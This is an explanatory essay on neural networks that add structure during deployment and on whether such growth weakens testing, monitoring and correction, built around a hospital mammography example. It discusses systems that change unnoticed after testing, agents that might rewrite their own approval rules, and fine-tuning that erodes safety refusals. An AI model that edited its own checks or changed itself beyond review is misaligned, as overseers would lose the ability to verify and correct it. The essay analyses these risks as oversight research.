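# Is it a safety concern when a learning system adds to its own structure? Oversight of self-directed structural change

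## What it means for a system to add capacity on its own initiative

Self-directed growth occurs when a learning system adds parts to its own structure without an outside signal triggering the change, which widens the range of things it could learn to do. Engineers of most machine-learning systems choose the structure before training and keep it unchanged once the system is in use, usually with training switched off. Researchers have experimented with networks that grow during training since at least the late 1980s, partly to avoid having to guess the right size in advance. Some recent designs let the growth continue after the system has gone into service. This raises a safety question because tests done before then don't cover the parts added later.

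### Weights, architecture and capacity

A neural network is a program made of many small units joined by connections. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its output. Training adjusts the weights gradually so that the network's outputs on known examples come closer to the right answers. Ordinary training does not change the network's architecture, sometimes called its topology, which consists of the number of units, the connections between them and the inputs the network receives.

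A structural change adds, removes or rewires a system's components, whereas a weight change adjusts the numbers inside existing ones. The difference matters because a system's capacity, the range of input-output behaviour it could learn, depends on its structure. Lecture notes from IIT Kharagpur similarly define a model's capacity as its ability to fit a wide variety of functions.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use a simple example. A learner labels points on a line between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_dxᵈ whose coefficients are the learner's weights. With d = 1 the polynomial is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so the learner can only split the points into a left group and a right group. If the true pattern is positive in the middle and negative at both ends, no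 choice of w₀ and w₁ will fit it, however long training runs. With d = 2, a suitable parabola fits. Raising the degree adds parabolas to the functions the learner can choose from, while a better training method would only change how it searches among straight lines. The larger family still includes every straight line, since w₂ can be set to zero.

Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, a paper on networks that grow while in service, makes the same point about networks in general. An architecture determines a family of functions, and training moves the network within that family but doesn't change the family itself. Xie adds that a network can be limited by its inputs as well as by its size. An image reader that receives today's scan but not last year's cannot compare the two, however large it is.

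Capacity concerns what a system could learn rather than what it does now. A network can gain capacity and behave exactly as before, at least for a while, and a weight change can transform its behaviour without changing its capacity. Not every structural change adds capacity. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, built a network whose units divide or die under a standing rule. When they moved a trained network to a narrower task, the rule mostly removed units.

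### A hospital with a new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses software to read mammograms and flag women to call back for further tests. The developers trained the software on images from one model of scanner, and the hospital later buys a different model.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on images from 115,973 women in the UK. The system flagged 6.3% of cases on an older scanner model and 10.9% on a newer model from the same manufacturer. The team later ran the system at twelve London sites without affecting anyone's care. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human readers flagged 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they flagged 5.3%. The researchers attributed the system's high rates at these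 sites to a broader shift between the 2016 images behind the original settings and the images of 2023.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that an update to a scanner's image-processing software can have the same effect as new hardware, and that the maker of the AI often has no control over such updates.

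There are three kinds of repair, each deeper than the last. The first moves the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, and leaves the weights and structure unchanged. Kelly and colleagues did this, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second retrains the weights on images from the new scanner. The third adds a component, typically an adapter. An adapter is a small trainable module that engineers attach to a large network without changing the network's own weights. It learns the peculiarities of the new scanner, while the original network keeps what it learned about the old one.

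Suppose the hospital's software can add adapters, either with or without a cue, which is an outside signal for a system to change its structure. In the cued version, a technician installs the scanner and enters it in the software's settings. That entry is the cue, and the software responds by adding and training an adapter. Because the technician knew the change was coming, they can keep the scanner out of clinical use until someone has tested the result. In the uncued version, nobody enters anything. The software compares incoming images with those it has handled before, and when the difference passes a threshold (a growth trigger), it adds and trains an adapter overnight. The next morning, the radiologists use the software without knowing that it has a new adapter.

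Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Continual Active Learning Using Pseudo-Domains for Limited Labelling Resources* that a system might do without the cue because hospitals record details such as a scanner's name and serial number too inconsistently for software to rely on them. Their system detects a new kind of image unaided, has a radiologist label some examples, and retrains. It shows initiative but does not grow, because it adds no network component. Self-directed growth requires both, so the hospital's adapter, which grows in response to a cue, does not qualify either.

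*CoRE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the published system closest to the hospital example, a network trained to outline lesions on brain scans. It learned twelve tasks in succession, each with its own combination of disease and MRI setting. The paper contrasts three designs: a fixed pool of adapters that all tasks share, a new adapter for every task, and growth on demand. Its network uses the third, adding an adapter only when two separate measures of novelty both indicate that the existing ones do not cover the new data. It averaged 79.9% on a standard measure of overlap with expert outlines, against 77.4% for the best competing method that learned the tasks in sequence, so there are ordinary engineering reasons to want this kind of system. *MedCRP-CL* (2026) describes a similar medical-imaging design that adds new adapters for each newly discovered type of image. The system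 in *CoRE* has only limited initiative, however, because a person still announces where each task begins and the system decides only whether and where to grow.

### Four senses of "own initiative"

A system can add capacity on its own initiative without wanting anything, since comparing a measured number with a threshold is enough. Initiative has several parts, and a system can have some without the others. *When, where, and how to add new neurons to ANNs* (Maile, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) separates the questions of when to add units, where, how many, and with what starting weights. It observes that most earlier work concentrated on the starting weights and added units on a fixed schedule, which leaves the engineer in charge of the timing. For oversight, the most important questions are when, where and how many units are added, and who controls the rule for adding them.

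The *moment* is when, if ever, the hospital's software grows. The *place* is which part of the network receives the new component. An adapter near the input might compensate for a change in image contrast, while one near the output could more directly affect which cases the software flags. The *amount* is how many components the software adds and how large they are. Growth can get out of control. *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (2025) reports that a network that could grow but not prune did about as well at a simulated landing task as one that did both, but underwent "explosive structural expansion".

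The *rule* is the procedure that determines the other three. In all the image readers above, the system runs a rule that people wrote. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues also consider agents that can revise the part of themselves that selects and approves changes. A hospital system like this could relax its own novelty threshold or drop a requirement that new adapters pass a test.

| System | Moment | Place | Amount | Rule |
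|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on a fixed schedule | People | People | People | People |
| Brain-scan reader of Chen and colleagues | People announce each task; the system's measurements settle whether it grows | System | System, in adapters of a preset size | People |
| Dividing units of Jin and Li | System, at a check every 100 training updates | System | System, within a preset budget | People |
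| Agent that can edit its own approval rule, as in Wang and colleagues | System | System | System | System |

### What oversight consists of

Oversight is the work of testing a system, monitoring it in use, approving changes to it, and correcting it when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person, institution, or separate piece of software that does this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "control" as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, which covers the monitoring and correction parts of oversight. Testing and approval come earlier, before anyone relies on the system or on a changed version of it.

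In the hospital, testing means running the software on old mammograms whose outcomes doctors already know. Monitoring means watching figures such as the weekly recall rate. This is hard because cancers are rare. The London trial had 73 screen-detected cancers in 9,266 cases, and Kelly and colleagues saw so much variation from week to week that they warn that drift is hard to detect at all. Approval means that someone with authority accepts a new version before patients depend on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions, lists several options for correction, including freezing learning, going back to a saved version, narrowing the conditions in which the system may operate, and requiring human review.

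### The argument for concern

The case for treating self-directed growth as a safety concern has four premises.

1. Tests and monitors are evidence about the system as it was when someone examined it.
2. A structural change can alter what the system may come to do.
3. If the system picks the moment of the change, no check follows unless something else detects the change.
4. Repeated changes can take the system beyond what the evidence supports, or beyond what correction can reach.

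If all four hold, people can come to rely on a system that nobody has examined in its current form and that they may no longer be able to correct.

Several papers support the first premise. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that today's safety methods mainly certify "snapshots" of behaviour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, specify which model version they cover and what events should reopen them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the possibility that a model that was safe at release could drift as it goes on learning, either because someone feeds it malicious data or because new learning erases its safety training. These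 points apply to anything that alters a system after it has been examined, not only to structural change.

The second premise introduces structure and relies on the distinction the polynomial illustrates. A test of the straight-line learner could in principle cover everything a straight line can do, but it would provide no information about parabolas.

The third premise depends on a side effect of cues. The technician who enters the new scanner thereby knows that a change is coming and can arrange a test. Without the cue, the technician wouldn't know this unless someone had built a substitute. Some designs also have no natural pause at which a check could happen. Jin and Li present it as a convenience that their method has "no step at which training has to be stopped, inspected or restarted".

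The fourth premise contains two claims, one about evidence and one about correctability. Each extra power in the polynomial lets the learner fit its existing examples at least as well as before, so a rule that rewards fit can keep allowing additions long after the examples stop justifying them. What matters then is the reachable set, which is everything the system could come to compute through the changes its own rules allow. Correctability is how far later correction still changes the system's behaviour in general. Wang and colleagues suspect that a system could keep passing familiar tests while feedback has less and less effect on its general behaviour, perhaps because the system absorbs each correction as an isolated exception.

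Critics dispute every premise, and some object to the argument as a whole. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that freezing a deployed system is often the worse choice, because the world keeps changing and a fixed system falls behind. Weight changes can also overturn a system's behaviour, so singling out structure may be a mistake. Xie maintains that growth is harmless if each addition leaves the outputs unchanged when the system makes it and enters service only after the new version has beaten the old one on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). A few lines of code could replace the missing cue by notifying staff whenever the system adds a component. A growth budget, a preset limit on how much structure a system may add, can stop runaway expansion, and Jin and Li's network already has one. Wang and colleagues grant that networks which never modify themselves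 can lose the ability to learn from new experience, so the loss of correctability may have little to do with growth. A fixed rule that adds an adapter when images look unfamiliar pursues no goal, so worries about agents that rewrite themselves to get what they want may not apply to it.

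## How a learning system decides to grow without being told

The imagined hospital software grows when incoming images look different enough. Published systems use two main tests for when to grow. Some compare new data with a record of old data and add a component when nothing in the record matches. Others track the training process and add a component where the weights keep changing without making progress.

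### Adding a category when nothing matches

Adaptive resonance theory is an early example and one of the easiest to follow. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg presented it as a network design in *A Massively Parallel Architecture for a Self-Organizing Neural Pattern Recognition Machine* (1987). The network sorts patterns into categories without labels. Each pattern is a list of features that are either on or off, and each category stores a prototype, the set of features its members have in common.

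When a pattern arrives, the network picks the category whose prototype resembles it most. It then computes the fraction of the pattern's active features that the prototype also has, and compares that fraction with a setting between 0 and 1 called vigilance. If the fraction is at least as high as the vigilance, the pattern joins the category and the network trims the prototype to the features the two have in common. If not, the network tries the next category. If every category fails, the pattern becomes the prototype of a new one.

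Suppose a pattern has five active features and the best category shares three of them. The match is 3/5, or 0.6. With vigilance at 0.7, the category fails, and if no other category passes, the network adds one. With vigilance at 0.5, the same pattern would join the existing category and the network would not grow.

Nobody tells the network that a new kind of pattern has appeared, or how many kinds to expect. The designer does control how finely it sorts them, because a higher vigilance setting produces more and narrower categories. The 1987 design draws new categories from a fixed pool of unused units, so growth stops when the pool runs out.

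### From task labels to novelty detection

Modern networks can also grow to avoid losing skills they have already learned. Training a network on new material changes the weights that stored the old, and researchers call the loss that can result catastrophic forgetting. To prevent it, Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) adding a separate network, called a column, for each new task and freezing the earlier columns. The new column can draw on the older ones through sideways connections but can't alter them.

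This prevents forgetting, but the network grows only when someone signals a new task. It also adds a column for every task, even one that is nearly the same as an earlier task.

Task-free methods do without the announcement. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, built a system out of experts, each a network that handles part of the data. An expert has a classifier, which labels images, and a density model, which estimates how likely an image is, given the ones the expert learned from. When a labelled example arrives, each expert gets a score:

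score = (examples the expert already has) × (probability it gives the label) × (probability it gives the image)

An untrained stand-in also gets a score, with a constant, α, in place of the number of examples. If the stand-in has the highest score, no existing expert accounts for the example.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an expert has 5,000 examples and its two probabilities multiply to 0.000001. Its score is 0.005. If α is 1 and the stand-in's probabilities multiply to 0.01, the stand-in scores higher, at 0.01, and gets the example. If the expert's probabilities had multiplied to 0.001, the expert would have scored 5 and kept the example.

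One odd image is not enough to train a network, so the system stores it in a short-term memory. When the memory is full, at 500 or 1,000 examples in most of the experiments, the system stops taking in data and trains a new expert on the stored examples. Lee and colleagues call this a sleep phase. Unlike Jin and Li's dividing units, this system happens to have a natural pause in which someone could inspect the change.

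The Dirichlet process in the title is a statistical model for sorting data into an unknown number of groups, and α sets how readily it creates a new group. For three of the image-classification experiments, Lee and colleagues set α so that the system would create 2, 5 and 20 experts, matching the number of tasks in each. The system never saw a task label, but its α setting reflected the researchers' knowledge of how many tasks there were.

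*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method closer to the hospital example. The system, SEMA, adds adapters to a large image network. Each adapter has a descriptor, a small network that learns to compress and reconstruct the internal signals the adapter was trained on. A descriptor reconstructs familiar signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error measures novelty.

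Raw errors aren't comparable between descriptors, so SEMA converts each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds that descriptor's average error. Suppose a descriptor's errors average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and new data produces an error of 2.9. The z-score is (2.9 − 2.0)/0.5 = 1.8. If the threshold is 1, SEMA treats the data as new to that descriptor. SEMA adds an adapter only if the data is new to every descriptor at that layer, so a z-score of 0.4 from any other descriptor there would prevent the addition.

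The system repeats the check from the earlier layers to the later ones, so it decides where to grow as well as whether to. In a demonstration with five tasks and growth allowed in only one layer, it added adapters for the first three tasks and reused them for the last two. But SEMA still depends partly on task boundaries. It scans the data once as each new task arrives, and it can add at most one adapter per layer per task. Chen and colleagues' brain-scan reader works similarly. Wang, Lu and colleagues leave for future work a system that can grow at any moment, without task boundaries.

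*Directed Structural Adaptation to Overcome Statistical Conflicts and Enable Continual Learning* (Erden and Faltings, 2024) describes PREVAL, a system that needs no task labels. Once a network has settled on a task, PREVAL trains a second network to predict the first one's inputs and internal states from the states nearer its output. These predictions are mostly accurate on familiar data. If too many fail on a new batch for every model the system has, it starts another model from scratch. It adds models only during training. Once in use, it sends each image to the existing model that fits best, so an overseer would at least know when growth could occur.

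### Growing where the weights are stuck

A novelty detector can miss data that looks familiar but that the network still can't learn. Triggers that track training are meant for this case. During training, a weight stops moving when it has reached a good value, but it can also stay in place because half the examples push it up and the other half push it down.

Erden and Faltings built their growth method, DIRAD, around this difference, and illustrate it with a small logic problem. The network has two inputs, each −1 or +1, and should output +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Consider the weight on the connection from the second input to the output:

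| First input | Second input | Right output | Push on the second input's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | Up |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | Up |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | Down |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | Down |

If each push has size 1, the pushes add up to zero, but their sizes add up to 4. Ordinary training would stop here, with the problem unsolved. DIRAD grows when the net push is near zero but the total size of the pushes is well above zero.

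The table shows that the second input's weight should be positive when the first input is −1 and negative when it is +1. DIRAD therefore replaces the connection with a new node that multiplies the signal by an adjustable factor, then connects the first input to that factor. At first the node doesn't change the output. As training continues, the first input comes to control the sign, and the pushes no longer cancel.

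DIRAD makes one addition at a time on the pathway to a given output, and only after every component on that pathway is stuck. In one run, it learned to tell handwritten sixes from sevens with 6 hidden nodes and 15 connections. Erden and Faltings calculate that even a small conventional network, with a single layer of 16 hidden units, would need 3,296 connections.

DIRAD detects conflict between examples in the same batch, while the Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network (SMGrNN) detects it over time. SMGrNN learns to control simulated machines by imitating an expert controller. It keeps a short history of each connection's weight updates and computes their mean and standard deviation. A connection counts as unstable if the mean is less than half a standard deviation from zero and the variance is large relative to the mean. For example, updates of +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 have a mean of 0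 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the connection is unstable. Four updates of +0.2 have a standard deviation of 0, so the connection doesn't meet the test. The network inserts a relay node beside each unstable connection to give the signal a second route.

*Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* defines "self-motivated" to mean that internal signals alone drive the structural changes, with no growth schedule, external reward or other global guidance. The network is less independent than the name suggests, because its updates come from comparing its actions with the expert's, so an outside standard still drives growth indirectly. The network also adds some connections at random, and always does so when it finds no unstable ones. It therefore grows at every growth step, whether or not its own measurements indicate a need, which probably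 helps explain why the version without pruning grew so rapidly.

SoftModel, the growing network that Xie designed, condenses the same idea into one number for each unit, the instability signal:

u = 1 − |average update| / average |update|

The numerator averages the updates with their signs, so opposite updates cancel. The denominator averages their sizes. If every update is +0.1, both averages are 0.1 and u = 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. If the updates alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the average update is 0 while the average size is still 0.1, so u = 1. With three updates up for every one down, the average update is 0.05 and u = 0.5. SoftModel uses running averages that give recent updates more weight, so u settles at about 0.97 when the updates strictly alternate.

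Xie takes a high u as a sign that the unit lacks the capacity to reconcile conflicting data, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation. A high u can also occur when radiologists disagree about near-identical mammograms. The updates then alternate however many units the network has, because no function of the image gives both answers. Training steps that are too large can also raise u, by making a weight overshoot in one direction and then the other. SoftModel therefore uses u only to suggest where to grow, and decides whether to grow by testing on held-out data.

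A system can also change its structure without any such diagnosis while it is running. *Self-Constructing Neural Networks through Random Mutation* describes a network that starts with no neurons or connections and builds itself through random changes. The network kept a simulated body moving while the researchers disabled limbs and changed the goal of the task. Growth therefore doesn't require a measured trigger, though a trigger makes it much easier to predict.

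### How reliable the triggers are

Triggers in the published systems have missed something new and have fired when growth wouldn't help. They have also correctly detected a need for growth but still led to a poor addition.

PREVAL sometimes failed to notice new tasks. Erden and Faltings gave it three tasks in succession, each with two handwritten digits to tell apart, and ran the sequence eight times at each of four settings of one threshold. At the best setting, it missed at least one new task in one of the eight runs. At each of the two worst, it did so in three. These misses lowered accuracy. At one of the two worst settings, final accuracy on all six digits averaged 80% over the runs in which PREVAL noticed every task, but 69% over all eight runs. In a hospital, a miss would mean that the software kept reading the new scanner's images with components meant for the old one. Software that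 never grows unnecessarily can therefore still be unsafe, because it may fail to grow when it needs to.

These tests were also easier than ordinary use would be. PREVAL's design assumes that data for one task keeps coming until the system has learned it, and that no new task starts in the meantime. In *Continually Learning Structured Visual Representations via Network Refinement with Rerelation* (2025), Erden and Faltings criticise their own earlier method and that of Lee and colleagues for assuming that tasks are distinct and that data for each arrives in bulk. This holds in offline experiments but not when data arrives gradually. A hospital that replaced its scanners one by one, for example, would produce a mixed stream of data from old and new scanners.

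Their newer method represents a handwritten digit as a diagram of features and relations. It removes parts that don't recur often enough and adds conditions when its predictions conflict. It doesn't need to be told where one task ends and the next begins, but so far it is slow, and they have shown it working only on simple two-dimensional shapes.

A system that recognises something as new may still fail to use the new component properly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with 20 tasks, the experts' average accuracy on their own tasks barely fell, from 55.4% just after training to 55.2% at the end. But the system picked the right expert for an image only 31% of the time, and 48% of the time in an easier experiment with five tasks. Anyone testing such a system would need to examine both the components and how the system chooses between them.

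SEMA's results are more encouraging for an overseer. Wang, Lu and colleagues varied the novelty threshold and found that over a wide range, accuracy changed only slightly while the number of adapters changed a good deal. A cautious operator could therefore raise the threshold to have fewer new components to check, with little loss of accuracy. Very high thresholds, however, allowed too little growth for the system to adapt properly.

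Xie reports false alarms as well as successes. On a task of copying sequences after a delay, the original trigger reached its limit of eight growth events in every run, and the network's running score was 0.32 below a fixed network's. On a stream of temperature records with no lasting change to learn, an early version accepted eight additions in response to noise, and Xie counts all eight as mistakes. A redesigned trigger, which tries more training before growth, stopped firing both when the network had already mastered the task and when the task was unlearnable. It still couldn't, within the training allowed, rebuild a network that had started out far too small.

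In another experiment, Xie deliberately started some networks with too little capacity for their task. The trigger for growth was a stall in the network's progress rather than a high u, and it fired on all five seeds (runs with different random starting points). The network tried to grow between two and six times on each seed, but the held-out test accepted growth on only two seeds, where error fell by a large amount, 35% and 64%. On the other three, the trial training after each addition made the network worse, so the test rejected the additions. The trigger correctly indicated on every seed that the network was too small, but that didn't ensure that the additions would help. When networks started with enough capacity, how much they grew was unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

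### What growth gains

The performance case for allowing growth is reasonably strong, though narrower than it first appears. Wang, Lu and colleagues compared SEMA with a version that kept only the adapters from its first task. Growth raised final accuracy from 83.7% to 89.6% on a varied set of image tasks, and from 49.9% to 53.3% on a set of photographs that are especially hard for image classifiers.

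Lee and colleagues' system had its largest advantage over the other networks when there were many tasks. With 100 kinds of object spread over 20 tasks, it reached 20.1% accuracy, against 10.0% for a fixed network that rehearsed stored examples and 2.4% for one that just kept training. It was also larger, with 19.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) against 11.2 million. But size can't fully explain the advantage, because with ten kinds of object in five tasks, it scored slightly higher than the rehearsing network, 45.2% against 44.0%, with fewer than half as many parameters.

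Xie tested more directly whether capacity follows demand. Growing and fixed networks each started with 12,020 parameters, not counting the output layers for the classes. Both learned from the same stream of 600,000 examples, with new classes added until there were about 400. The growing networks ended 4.6 to 4.9 times larger than they began, after 15 to 19 accepted additions. By the paper's own scoring, they overtook the fixed network on four of five seeds.

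On four of the five seeds, the growing network took a lasting lead, but by then it was 1.47, 2.28, 2.94 and 4.27 times as large as its rival. The count of four also depends on a rule Xie set in advance, which excludes any comparison made too soon after an addition. On one of those four seeds, the growing network was clearly ahead in the middle of the run, at about 0.50 against 0.31, but behind at the last checkpoint, 0.222 to 0.265. The rule excluded that last result. Without the rule, the growing network finished ahead on three seeds of five.

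Growth also has to keep pace with the data. In an earlier round, the growing networks started with 5,020 parameters and new classes came faster. They grew to about 40,000 parameters but overtook the fixed network on only two seeds. The system needed roughly 30,000 to 40,000 examples to try out and accept each addition, so the need for capacity rose faster than the system could add it.

This evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and its models have tens of thousands of parameters, while large language models have billions. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a network that is large from the start. Xie included one in a different experiment, on five successive tasks with handwritten digits. Networks that grew to an average of 7,117 parameters did better than those that stayed small, but they reached only 58.0% accuracy, while networks that started with about 8,273 parameters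 reached 75.4%. In another comparison, a growing network and a transformer (the design behind most language models) of about the same final size performed equally well once both could learn to estimate their own uncertainty.

A better argument is that growth may help a network keep its ability to learn. Xie trained networks on a sequence of forty tasks and measured accuracy on each new task after one pass through its data. Over the sequence, this accuracy fell by 4.9 to 10.8 percentage points in the small fixed networks. In the growing networks, the change ranged from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 2.6, and their decline was smaller on all ten seeds. This experiment also had no network that was large from the start, so we can't tell whether growth preserved the ability to learn or whether spare capacity would have done the same.

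Growth is most useful when nobody can predict how much a system will have to learn. A hospital that expects to use two scanner models over the life of its software could install two adapters at the start, test both and turn growth off. If a hospital takes images from dozens of clinics that replace their scanners on different schedules, it has a better reason to let the software add adapters as the scanners change, but it would also have more additions to check.

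### What "initiative" amounts to

In the systems with measured triggers, the designer sets the rule, including the threshold and the kind of component to add. The data then determine when and how often the system adds one.

The division isn't exact, because earlier data can change how sensitive a rule is to later data. SEMA's threshold is a fixed number of standard deviations, but the system calculates the standard deviation from earlier data. In the earlier example, an error of 2.9 gave a z-score of 1.8. If the descriptor had learned from more varied images and its errors had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same error would give a z-score of 0.6, and the system would add nothing. A messy first month could make the software slower to grow for as long as it used that descriptor.

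Because growth depends on the incoming data, two hospitals could buy identical software on the same day and have different networks a year later, even if no one at either hospital changed a setting. Anyone who can influence the data can also influence the growth, deliberately or not, even without access to the software. An engineer who knows the growth rule can predict what kind of component might appear and what would trigger it, but would also have to predict the data to say how many there will be by next year.

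## Changes that leave outputs the same when they are made

A growing system usually adds parts to a network that already works, and a new unit with random connections would disturb the network's outputs until training adjusted those connections. Engineers can avoid this with a function-preserving change, which alters the structure but leaves every output the same at the moment it is made. They usually give the new unit an outgoing weight of zero, so whatever number it produces is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the rest of the network.

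### Copies and zeros

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced function-preserving changes to save training time. Engineers who try successively larger networks normally train each one from scratch, which can take weeks. The method instead starts the larger network from what the smaller one has learned. The paper also suggests using it for systems that keep learning for years and need more capacity as their data accumulates.

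Net2Net widens a layer by copying units. Suppose a unit's output is h and the next layer multiplies it by 6. The method adds a second unit with the same incoming weights and gives each of the two an outgoing weight of 3. The next layer still receives 3h + 3h = 6h, so the network's output doesn't change. But exact copies can receive the same adjustments in training, which would make the second unit redundant. The usual remedy is to add a little noise to the copy, so the outputs before and after widening match only approximately.

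Net2Net deepens a network by inserting a layer that passes its input through unchanged. This works for units that use relu, a function that returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, because applying relu twice gives the same result as applying it once. It doesn't work for the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, because applying the sigmoid a second time changes the result. For example, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, but the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62.

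Many later methods use zeros instead. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, grew a language model from 12 layers to 48 and from 253 million parameters to 857 million. Each new layer's output was multiplied by a single number, called a gate, that started at zero. The small and large models gave identical outputs on a batch of test inputs.

Xie builds SoftModel's growth out of similar operations:

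| Change | What starts at zero | Effect on existing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Widen a layer | Weights leading out of the new units | None |
| Deepen the network | Output weights of a new block, which adds its result to the signal passing through | None |
| Add an input | Weights leading out of the new input | None, whatever value the input takes |
| Add an output class | Weights leading into the new class's score, which has a fixed starting value of −10 | Old probabilities shift by less than 0.001 |

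The new class is an exception because a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1. The classifier raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so adding a class always lowers the old probabilities. Only a score of minus infinity would leave them unchanged, and training could never raise such a score. If two classes each have a score of 0, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding a third class with a score of −10 lowers both to about 0.49999. The shift is this small only if at least one old class has a score well above −10. If both old scores were also −10, the new class would have a probability of one third.

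### A network with one unit

Suppose a network with a single ReLU unit computes f(x) = 2·relu(x). It outputs 2 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1. A new training example has x = −1 and a correct output of 1.

Training measures the error as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. It then adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error rises as the weight increases. At x = −1 the relu unit outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if either of the network's two weights changes slightly. Both gradients are zero, so the network can't learn this example however often it appears.

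Now add a second unit, relu(−x), with an outgoing weight v that starts at 0:

f(x) = 2·relu(x) + v·relu(−x)

No output changes, because v is 0. But v has a gradient at x = −1:

(output − right answer) × relu(1) = (0 − 1) × 1 = −1

With a step size of 0.5, training moves v from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The output at x = −1 is now 0.5, halfway to the right answer. The output at x = 1 is still 2. At x = −3, which had no training example, the output has risen from 0 to 1.5.

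Besides lacking a gradient, the old network could not give the right answer at both x = −1 and x = 1 with any setting of its two weights. With different weights, its one unit could have computed relu(−x), which gives 1 at x = −1, but the output at x = 1 would then have been 0. The larger network gives the right answer at both points when v = 1. It gained this capacity when the new unit was added, before any output had changed.

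The kind of unit added also matters. A copy of the original unit would output 0 at x = −1 too, leaving the example unlearnable. More generally, *Embedding Principle* (2021) proves that whenever a network's gradients are all zero, there is a way to widen it that preserves its function and keeps all the gradients at zero.

### Testing just after the change

Suppose the hospital's software adds an adapter at midnight through a function-preserving change, and an automatic test runs five minutes later, before the adapter has been trained. The results must match the previous day's. The test could reveal a programming error in the growth step, but it gives no evidence of what the adapter will do, because any adapter added correctly in this way would pass. Yet the software's reachable set has grown if it could previously change only its weights.

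Testing is more useful after the adapter has been trained and before it is used with the first patient. By then the outputs may have changed a great deal, even if the original weights have not. In one of Lok's experiments, the original weights stayed fixed while the new layers trained on text from books. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 25.9 to more than 90 on its original kind of text. The new layers came after the old ones, so everything the old layers computed had to pass through them.

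Xie sees an advantage for oversight in function-preserving changes. The addition itself doesn't change the outputs, so in Xie's view any later difference in performance is due to the new component, which the system can remove if necessary. This is only partly right, because SoftModel's old weights keep training alongside the new ones, and a later difference could come from either. Removing the component also wouldn't undo what the old weights had learned in the meantime. Restoring an earlier version would, and SoftModel keeps those.

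### The case that structure isn't special

A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why growth deserves special attention, since weight changes alone can transform what a system does. Recent research on language models supports this objection. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use.

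Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples without adding any components. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 75%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell much less, from 69% to 55%.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that harmless fine-tuning made two smaller models less safe with both datasets they tried. The size of the effect depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed changed the share of unsafe requests the model complied with from 73% to 82%. The effect was far smaller when one of the models trained on its own answers to the same questions, so the cause seems to be mainly the new content and not the mechanics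 of training. This suggests that what a system learns can matter more than which of its parts do the learning.

Weight changes can also look harmless at first. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Safety behaviour is sensitive to a small number of directions in which the weights can move, and the first steps of fine-tuning may avoid them. But each step changes the direction of the next, so later steps can turn towards the sensitive directions. Under the theory's assumptions, movement in those directions grows early on with at least the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement. Damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, and at exactly the fourth power, doubling the training would multiply it by about 16. A test after the first few steps could be as falsely reassuring as one just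 after a function-preserving change.

Growing a model can even preserve its earlier abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) taught new tasks to a language model with a billion parameters, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by duplicating some of its units and training only the duplicates. When the new task was very different from the model's earlier training, ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning to nearly zero. The version that grew kept almost all of its accuracy and learned the new tasks about as well. Lok's result shows that keeping the old weights fixed doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities, so an overseer would have to measure this for each design.

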